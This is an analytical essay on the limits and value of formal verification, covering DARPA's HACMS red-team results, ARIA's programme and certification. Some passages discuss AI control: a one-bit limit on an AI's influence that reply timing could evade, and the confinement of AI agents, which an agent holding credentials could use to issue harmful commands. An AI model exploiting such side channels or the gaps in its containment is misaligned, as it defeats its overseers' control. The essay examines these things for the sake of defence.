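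Dickson gives the example of the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers formally verified its internal design but proved nothing about the landing, and a defective transistor could still have caused a failure. To predict a physical process, a model also needs the starting state of that process. For the effect of a virus on a person, this might mean detailed measurements of a human body. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models. If writing adequate models takes a superintelligent AI, the models would come too late to make such an AI safe.

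He also asks how a buyer could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, but accepts that the hardware must then resist tampering.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that scientists do not know the function of about 40 per cent of human RNA, and that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require understanding biology far better than they do now. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

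### Conservative models

Ammann's main reply is that a model doesn't have to be exact. A model that only limits a temperature to below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. Engineers also don't need to know the exact starting state, only a range that contains it. A proof has to hold for every case the model allows, so it also holds for the real system if the real behaviour is one of those cases.

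Ammann applies this to viruses. To show that a virus can't infect people, it might be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in, without simulating a body. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which she accepts for the sake of caution. But it depends on knowing every way a virus can enter a cell, and a genetic sequence could also do harm in other ways, such as by making a bacterium produce a toxin.

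In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, proposes avoiding the biological model. A safety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and a synthesis machine would make only those. The proof would then have to show that the machine makes only listed sequences, which is much easier to specify than harmlessness. The board could still make mistakes, and someone might tamper with the machine.

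Another reply is that a guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm. Martinez Suñe points out, in answer to Dickson, that the framework does not require a failure rate of zero. But that limit is only as reliable as the probabilities in the model, and an attacker can make an unlikely event happen by trying repeatedly.

These replies apply to some systems much better than to others:

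| | Conservative bounds | Probabilities | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Work well, because people can list what an operating system or network may do | Mainly useful for cryptography and random algorithms | Easy for sizes, formats and error codes |
| Chips | Work for signal delays and voltages, at some cost in speed | Suit ageing and chance faults, but not deliberate ones such as Rowhammer | Can detect many memory errors, but not most leaks |
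| Machines | Work where the physics is well understood, but wide bounds make the machine less useful | Hold while conditions resemble those in which engineers collected the data | Works if the sensors are reliable and a safe fallback exists |
| People | Can limit which commands a person may give, but hardly what the person does with an answer | Can work for large groups, but not for individuals or attackers | May notice harm only after it has happened |

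Ammann largely agrees about people. She considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for power grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well.

A comment under her post, apparently by Hatfield-Dodds, objects that advocates limit the approach to well-understood systems when discussing feasibility, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. The comment also calls the claim that useful conservative models are feasible "risible" and asks for a demonstration. Another commenter replied that the framework had been published less than a year earlier.

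The demand for a demonstration is reasonable, because a conservative model can be correct but useless. On ice, a car might brake at only 1 m/s². A controller that always assumed this would need about 206 metres of clear road before it let a car travelling at 72 km/h accelerate. The proof would be valid, but the car would be too restricted to sell. For a model of how people react to an AI's answers, the only safe bound might be that anything could happen, which would not support any useful proof.

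Ammann proposes a way to limit an AI's influence on people that doesn't require such a model. If a proof shows that a problem has only one correct answer, the AI can either give that answer or decline, so it conveys at most one bit of its own choosing. But a commenter notes that the AI could also convey information through the time it takes to reply. The one-bit limit holds only if the system hides differences in reply time.

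### Proving more of the system

Developers can reduce the gap by extending the proof to the surrounding code or to a lower level. CompCert's developer extended the proof to the number conversions, and DeepMind verified Signal's compiled program. Chaudhuri and colleagues say that real vulnerabilities often lie between a design and its implementation. Antithesis, which sells software testing, argues the same about Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. It says developers who start from a formally verified design avoid a great many bugs, but their code is only as sound as their assumptions.

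Extending a proof to the unverified layers beneath it has become more attractive now that agents can write proofs, especially where the unverified code is only a few hundred lines long. But the lowest level always has to be modeled, since even a proof about a processor's circuits needs a model of transistors. Each layer added to the proof also adds definitions that people have to review.

### Testing the model

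Wherever the proof stops, engineers can test whether the real system behaves as the model assumes. Fonseca's team built a toolkit called PK for this. It includes three small programs that use Verdi's connection code without the proved part, and each checks one assumption, such as that messages between servers arrive intact. Another tool repeats and reorders network messages, interrupts disk writes and returns false errors from the operating system.

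PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs, including all the connection bugs except the one that exhausted the stack. The team built PK after finding those bugs, so this figure doesn't predict how well it would find new ones. But testers have much less to cover than in an unverified system, because they can leave out the proved code.

Engineers who compare a processor model with a real chip need to take tests from the model as well as from the real instruction set, to check that the chip can carry out everything the model permits. Tests taken only from the real instruction set would never find CompCert's PowerPC mistake, because its model allowed an instruction that the processor doesn't have.

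Tests of either kind are of limited use for physical properties that vary from one chip to the next or change with age.

### Monitoring the assumptions

A runtime monitor can check assumptions while the system is in use. Ammann describes a version of the Simplex architecture in which the monitor looks at least two steps ahead. If the main controller would take the system into a state the backup could no longer recover from, the backup takes over at the next step. The proof then has to cover only a short period at a time, so the model can be less accurate over long periods.

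It makes sense to monitor a proof's assumptions, because its guarantee depends on them. The comment that dismisses conservative models calls such monitoring an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. It would be pointless if the guarantee were unconditional. The word "guaranteed" can easily mislead people who don't know that a proof's guarantee is conditional.

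A monitor can detect only what its sensors measure, and the sensors can be wrong. It also needs a safe action to take. A car can brake and a server can reject a file whose stated size is impossible, but no fallback can make a leaked password secret again. If the monitor runs on the same computer as the system it monitors, a memory fault can disable both.

### Attacking the finished system

Developers can also let people or AI agents attack the complete system with its real compiler, operating system and hardware. This can expose differences that nobody thought to list, as it did with the Lean runtime. Such tests are also taking less work, and the lean-zip test took one person a weekend. The tester hid the proofs, which is worth copying because an attacker who believes the code is correct may give up early.

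Testers learn little from a failed attack about other kinds of attack. Csmith's random programs were well suited to finding errors in a compiler's optimisations, but they would not have revealed Rowhammer, and 105 million malformed archives would not reveal a timing leak. Testers therefore have to choose attacks for each place where the model may be wrong, including the hardware the system will run on.

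## From a verified component to a safer system

A red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission, can also test whether verified components reduce harm. The US defence research agency DARPA paid for such a test before AI agents could write proofs. In its HACMS programme, from 2012 to 2017, several teams used formal methods to rebuild the software of aircraft and ground vehicles, and a red team tried to break in.

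### The quadcopter and the helicopter

The aircraft were a hobbyist's quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a two-tonne helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the rules. The red team had the source code, all the design documents and six weeks for each assessment. At first the team could attack only from a distance. The programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

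Before the rebuild, the red team found serious flaws in every vehicle. The team connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. The builders' own account, *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that the team compromised the helicopter within an hour through configuration and memory faults in third-party components.

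The builders started with the quadcopter and rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code (DARPA's *HACMS*). They wrote much of the new code in Ivory, a language that rules out most memory errors. They then proved three properties of the whole aircraft:

- Its software is memory safe, so attacks that rely on memory errors fail.
- It discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid authentication.
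- Every valid message that reaches the aircraft eventually takes effect at the motor controller.

The last property does not cover messages blocked by radio jamming. After six weeks, the red team had failed to break in.

In the next phase, the builders deliberately added an unverified camera program that ran on Linux. The seL4 kernel kept it in one partition and the critical software in another. The red team started with administrator access to the Linux partition, as if it had already broken in. It destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying, but the aircraft flew on and the attackers could not get out of the partition. They could not get out of the partition on the helicopter either. DARPA reports that they also tried in flight, with two test pilots on board who noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

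The final flight demonstration took place on 9 February 2017, according to Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017). By the end of the programme, the helicopter had also withstood an infected USB device and malicious camera software that tried to change its route.

Much of each aircraft remained unverified:

| Part | Quadcopter | Helicopter |
|---|---|---|
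| Kernel of the mission computer, which handles communication | seL4, verified | seL4, verified |
| Operating system of the flight computer | eChronos, verified | VxWorks, unverified |
| Flight control code | Rewritten in Ivory | Partly rewritten in Ivory |
| Camera software and its Linux system | Unverified, in its own partition | Unverified, in its own partition |
| Tool that assembled the software | Mostly unverified | Mostly unverified |

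The builders accepted VxWorks because the helicopter's flight computer had no direct contact with the outside world. All its messages came through the mission computer.

### What the red team still found

DARPA writes that nobody has yet hacked the system. The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The FRACTURE Project* (2017), credits the builders with unprecedented security against many important kinds of attack, but says that vulnerabilities remained.

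Some weaknesses were in the specifications. The red team got an aircraft to violate its geofence, a software limit on where it may fly. It also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the vehicle's software relied on a poor model of how quickly it could slow down. Other weaknesses were in communications, much of which the programme had excluded early on. Draper also warns that non-experts may misuse the tools and believe they have stronger guarantees than they do.

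The builders quote a different passage, in which the red team reports finding no memory corruption and no breach of isolation in the verified components. The two accounts are compatible because the proved properties held, and the remaining problems were in what the specifications, models and scope of the work left out.

HACMS doesn't show how much of the improvement came from proofs. The original quadcopter had no security, and the builders added authentication, partitions and a safer language as well as proofs. A careful team could have made many of these changes without proving anything, and the program didn't test such a vehicle for comparison. The camera test is better evidence for the value of proof, because the attackers were already running their own code on the machine and the verified kernel had to contain it. Quanta Magazine (2016) notes that these attackers had more access than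 real ones could expect.

### Why a few components might be enough

The first reason to do this now is that AI is getting better at attacking software. Cade Metz of the New York Times wrote in November 2026 that leading AI systems find and exploit flaws "with stunning speed".

Proofs can rule out whole classes of these flaws. Heartbleed, discovered in 2014, was a missing bounds check in the cryptographic library OpenSSL. It let attackers read secret keys from any computer running an affected version, without leaving a trace. An attempt to prove that version memory safe would have failed at the missing check.

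Heartbleed also shows how much can depend on one component. Fisher and colleagues don't expect all software ever to be fully verified, and they recommend concentrating on components that can protect the rest, such as kernels, compilers, browsers and cryptographic code. DARPA adds parsers, because faulty ones account for a significant share of successful attacks. For infrastructure, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* suggests verified components that operators can add at the boundaries of existing networks.

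### Attackers can take another route

Attackers who can't exploit a coding error may guess a password, use a bad configuration or deceive an employee. In 2011, Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage demonstrated two car attacks that illustrate when a proof helps.

In one attack, they paired a device with the car over Bluetooth by trying eight or nine PINs a minute. Trying every four-digit PIN at that rate takes at most 21 hours. They then exploited a memory error in the Bluetooth software. Verified software would have stopped this attack even after they guessed the PIN.

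The other attack began with a virus on a repair shop's computer. When a mechanic connected that computer to a car, the virus could replace the software on the car's computers, because the car's design let any connected device do so. Proving the existing code memory safe would not have prevented this attack. The manufacturer would have needed a specification defining who may replace the software.

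HACMS did not protect against stolen credentials either. The builders assumed that an authorised user may give any command, even one that destroys the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no straightforward defence against an attacker who takes over such a user's identity.

Proofs can still make attacks more expensive. A flaw in a shared library may expose every machine that runs it, whereas a stolen password usually gives access to the accounts of one person or organisation. But an organisation with weak passwords may gain little from a verified kernel.

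### Memory-safe languages cost less

Languages such as Rust and Ivory prevent most memory errors without a separate proof for each program. Automatic analysis of ordinary code can also take little time. Fisher and colleagues describe a Facebook tool that checked each proposed change in under ten minutes, although only for null-pointer errors and resource leaks. If a developer only needs to rule out such errors, a full proof is probably not worth the effort.

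A proof is more useful for properties that a language can't enforce. The helicopter's builders checked a protocol that lets several ground stations share control. One station may be allowed to steer the camera but not to change the route, and the helicopter must reject any command that a station isn't allowed to give. A program can accept a forbidden command without having any memory errors. KRACK would likewise have worked against a Wi-Fi handshake written entirely in Rust.

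### Old systems stay in use

In 2025, 13 years after HACMS began, the US Air Force was only preparing to test software built with formal methods on its Reaper drones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*. A supporter of formal methods quoted in the article says the higher initial cost pays for itself because the method nearly eliminates debugging. Buyers with working systems have less to gain, since they have already paid for the debugging.

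HACMS showed how to improve an old system in stages. Boeing's engineers first ran the helicopter's existing mission software, including Linux, on top of seL4. This step alone protects little, because an attacker who breaks into the old software can still reach everything in the same partition. The engineers then moved critical functions out of Linux and rewrote them, but left the camera software in Linux.

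Someone still has to install the new components. In 2015 two researchers took remote control of a Jeep on a highway, which led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles. A proof would not have made those cars easier to update, but it would mean fewer urgent updates afterwards.

### Attackers can use proof tools too

An attacker may be able to use a model checker's counterexample as instructions for an attack. The HACMS red team found by hand an attack that records a valid message and resends it later. Draper then showed that its model checker could find the same attack in a model extracted from the program's code. Claude's work on open-source libraries exposed hundreds of bugs, and an attacker with a similar agent could keep such findings secret.

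Whether better proof tools help attackers or defenders more depends on the software's age and whether anyone still updates it. Developers of a new program can run the tools before release and fix the flaws they find. If they prove that the program is free of a certain class of flaw, attackers using the same tools won't find any flaws of that class, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. On old machines that nobody updates, attackers can keep exploiting any flaws the tools reveal.

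### ARIA's build-and-attack programme

ARIA is now running a test like HACMS in which AI does much of the proof work. Ammann's programme published a call for proposals on 20 May 2026 with two tracks, one for builders and one for attackers. The builders must produce security-critical components that are ready for real use, with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties and a clear statement of the threats and assumptions. A central red team attacks what they deliver in each eight-week cycle. Innovate UK Business Connect lists an award of £2 million to £3 million for the red team, which also uses AI tools.

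No results are public yet. ARIA has committed money to eight projects, but according to the funding page of Ammann's programme in early December 2026, the successful applicants to the first call were still to be announced "in the coming months". The page reported no attacks. A team starting that month would have time for about seven cycles before the programme ends.

Short cycles should help the builders, who can correct a specification before much of their work depends on it. The HACMS builders waited about a year and a half between assessments. But short cycles may also give the ARIA red team less time for each system. If it attacked seven systems one after another in every cycle, it would have eight days for each, whereas the HACMS red team had six weeks. AI tools could make up some of the difference.

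The results would be most informative if the red team also attacked an unverified version of each component, and ideally a version in a memory-safe language without proofs. The red team should also be free to attack the builders' assumptions, because otherwise a failed attack would mostly confirm what the proof had already established.

Even a component that survives every attack reduces harm only if people use it. ARIA considers this when it selects teams, and Innovate UK Business Connect lists the ability to bring the work into large-scale use among the selection criteria.

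### Convincing someone who did not write the proof

A water company that buys a verified firewall needs to know that the proof is about the firewall it received. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing even one bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and with a good hash function, nobody knows how to construct two files with the same fingerprint. If the theorem is about a compiled binary, the company can compute the fingerprint of its own copy and compare it with the one the proof refers to.

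A proof about source code leaves another gap, because the company runs the compiled binary. The company can compile the source itself and check that the result is identical to the binary it was given, or trust whoever compiled that binary. If it chooses to check, it must do so again after every update.

The manufacturer may want to keep the code secret. In that case it could publish a fingerprint h and a specification S, and use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the company of this statement:

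> There is a program c with fingerprint h, and a proof p that the checker accepts as showing that c satisfies S.

The company would see neither c nor p, but it still has to read S, which states what the manufacturer is promising.

Alternatively, in confidential computing, a processor runs the checker in a protected area of memory and signs a record of which program it ran and what the result was. This is usually faster, but the company must trust the processor's maker and hope that nobody has found a way to break the protection. Ammann writes that both techniques need more work before they suit this task. Proofs like the one about Signal, with its 6.5 million lines, would be demanding for them.

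Companies also need to combine parts from several suppliers. In HACMS, each component had a contract that listed assumptions about its surroundings and the guarantees that held if those assumptions were met. A tool then tried to prove that the components' guarantees implied the property required of the whole system. A supplier could share such a contract without revealing how its component works, and the buyer would have to show that the assumptions hold in the finished product.

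A regulator usually wants a broader argument called an assurance case, which is a tree of claims that each rest on smaller claims or on evidence. One HACMS claim was that the aircraft obeys only unmodified commands from its ground station. It rested on an argument that the encryption is correct and another that every command is decrypted before the aircraft acts on it. A tool rechecked the second argument whenever the design changed. Proofs can support some claims in an assurance case, but others need tests or expert judgement.

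### Certification in aviation and security

Aviation regulators already have rules for accepting formal proofs. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, lists objectives that developers must meet, with more objectives for software whose failure would be more dangerous. Under DO-333, a 2011 supplement, developers can use formal analysis instead of reviews or tests as evidence for some objectives. They must justify the method and its assumptions, and still run some tests on the real hardware.

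If a tool replaces a required check, the developer may have to show that the tool itself is reliable. Fisher and colleagues reported in 2017 that work was under way to meet such requirements for CompCert. For proofs by AI agents, a regulator could apply the requirement to the proof checker and ignore how the agent found the proof. People would still have to review the specification.

Certification already makes aircraft software much more expensive. Fisher and colleagues suggest spending part of the certification effort on proofs instead, which might improve quality and even lower the total cost. They also note that safety standards traditionally address random, independent failures, not deliberate attacks.

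Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, has seven assurance levels. The manufacturer states what its product protects against and what it assumes about its surroundings, and a laboratory evaluates a particular version against that statement. Only the highest levels require formal methods. Even level 7 requires a formal treatment only of the design, whereas the seL4 proofs also cover the code.

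A higher level means that the laboratory examined the manufacturer's claims more rigorously, but a product can reach a high level even if those claims cover few threats.

### Who answers for a wrong specification

A clear record of a program's specification and assumptions makes a failure easier to trace. Suppose a delivery drone with a verified geofence flies into a restricted area. If the program did what its specification required, the fault may lie with whoever approved the specification. If the program relied on a position sensor that gave false readings, investigators would turn to whoever promised the sensor was accurate. If the program violated its specification even though the assumptions held, investigators should suspect the checker, the model or the link between the proof and the installed program.

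A proof does not settle who pays if the system causes harm. An AI agent may have drafted the specification, an engineer may have approved it after a quick look, and the customer may have accepted it without reading it. Nobody can sue the agent, so the law has to divide responsibility among the people and companies involved.

Fisher and colleagues observe that society has traditionally not held software authors responsible for flaws in their code. If companies in some industries had to pay for the damage these flaws cause, verification might become a good investment. But if a valid proof automatically protected a company from liability, the company would have a reason to write a narrow specification and leave the remaining risk to its customers.

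### When people read "verified" as "safe"

In August 2017, Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* quoted Darren Cofer, who led the development team, as saying the team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker". Draper's report, published the next month, describes remaining vulnerabilities. Cofer's paper with his colleagues more carefully claims provable security against "many classes of cyber-attack". A buyer who read only the first statement could easily have skipped other precautions.

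Start-ups now sell AI verification to customers who may know little about proofs. One of them, Axiom Math, raised $200 million in March 2026. Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in The Indian Express article *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* that verification will not fix every problem in code, partly because people can't always specify what correct code should do.

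Sellers could reduce the confusion by replacing the word "verified" with a short statement of what they have proved. For the quadcopter, it might read: "This version ignores every malformed or unauthenticated message. The proof assumes working hardware and does not cover jamming or stolen credentials." A buyer can understand this without reading the proof and see which other protections are necessary.

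### The aims of the agents

A proof about a program doesn't show what the agent that wrote it is trying to achieve, and the agent may have access to email, money or other computers. Ammann's programme is therefore monitoring whether the most capable models are likely to remain steerable through 2030.

Verified software could help contain an AI agent. The seL4 kernel kept the red team inside the camera's partition without information about the attackers' intentions, and it could confine an agent the same way. But an agent confined that strictly can do little work for its owner, so people give agents access to the systems they are meant to operate. The HACMS aircraft had to carry out commands from every authorised user, even an order to crash. If an agent has an operator's credentials, a verified system will carry out the agent's harmful commands as well as its useful ones.
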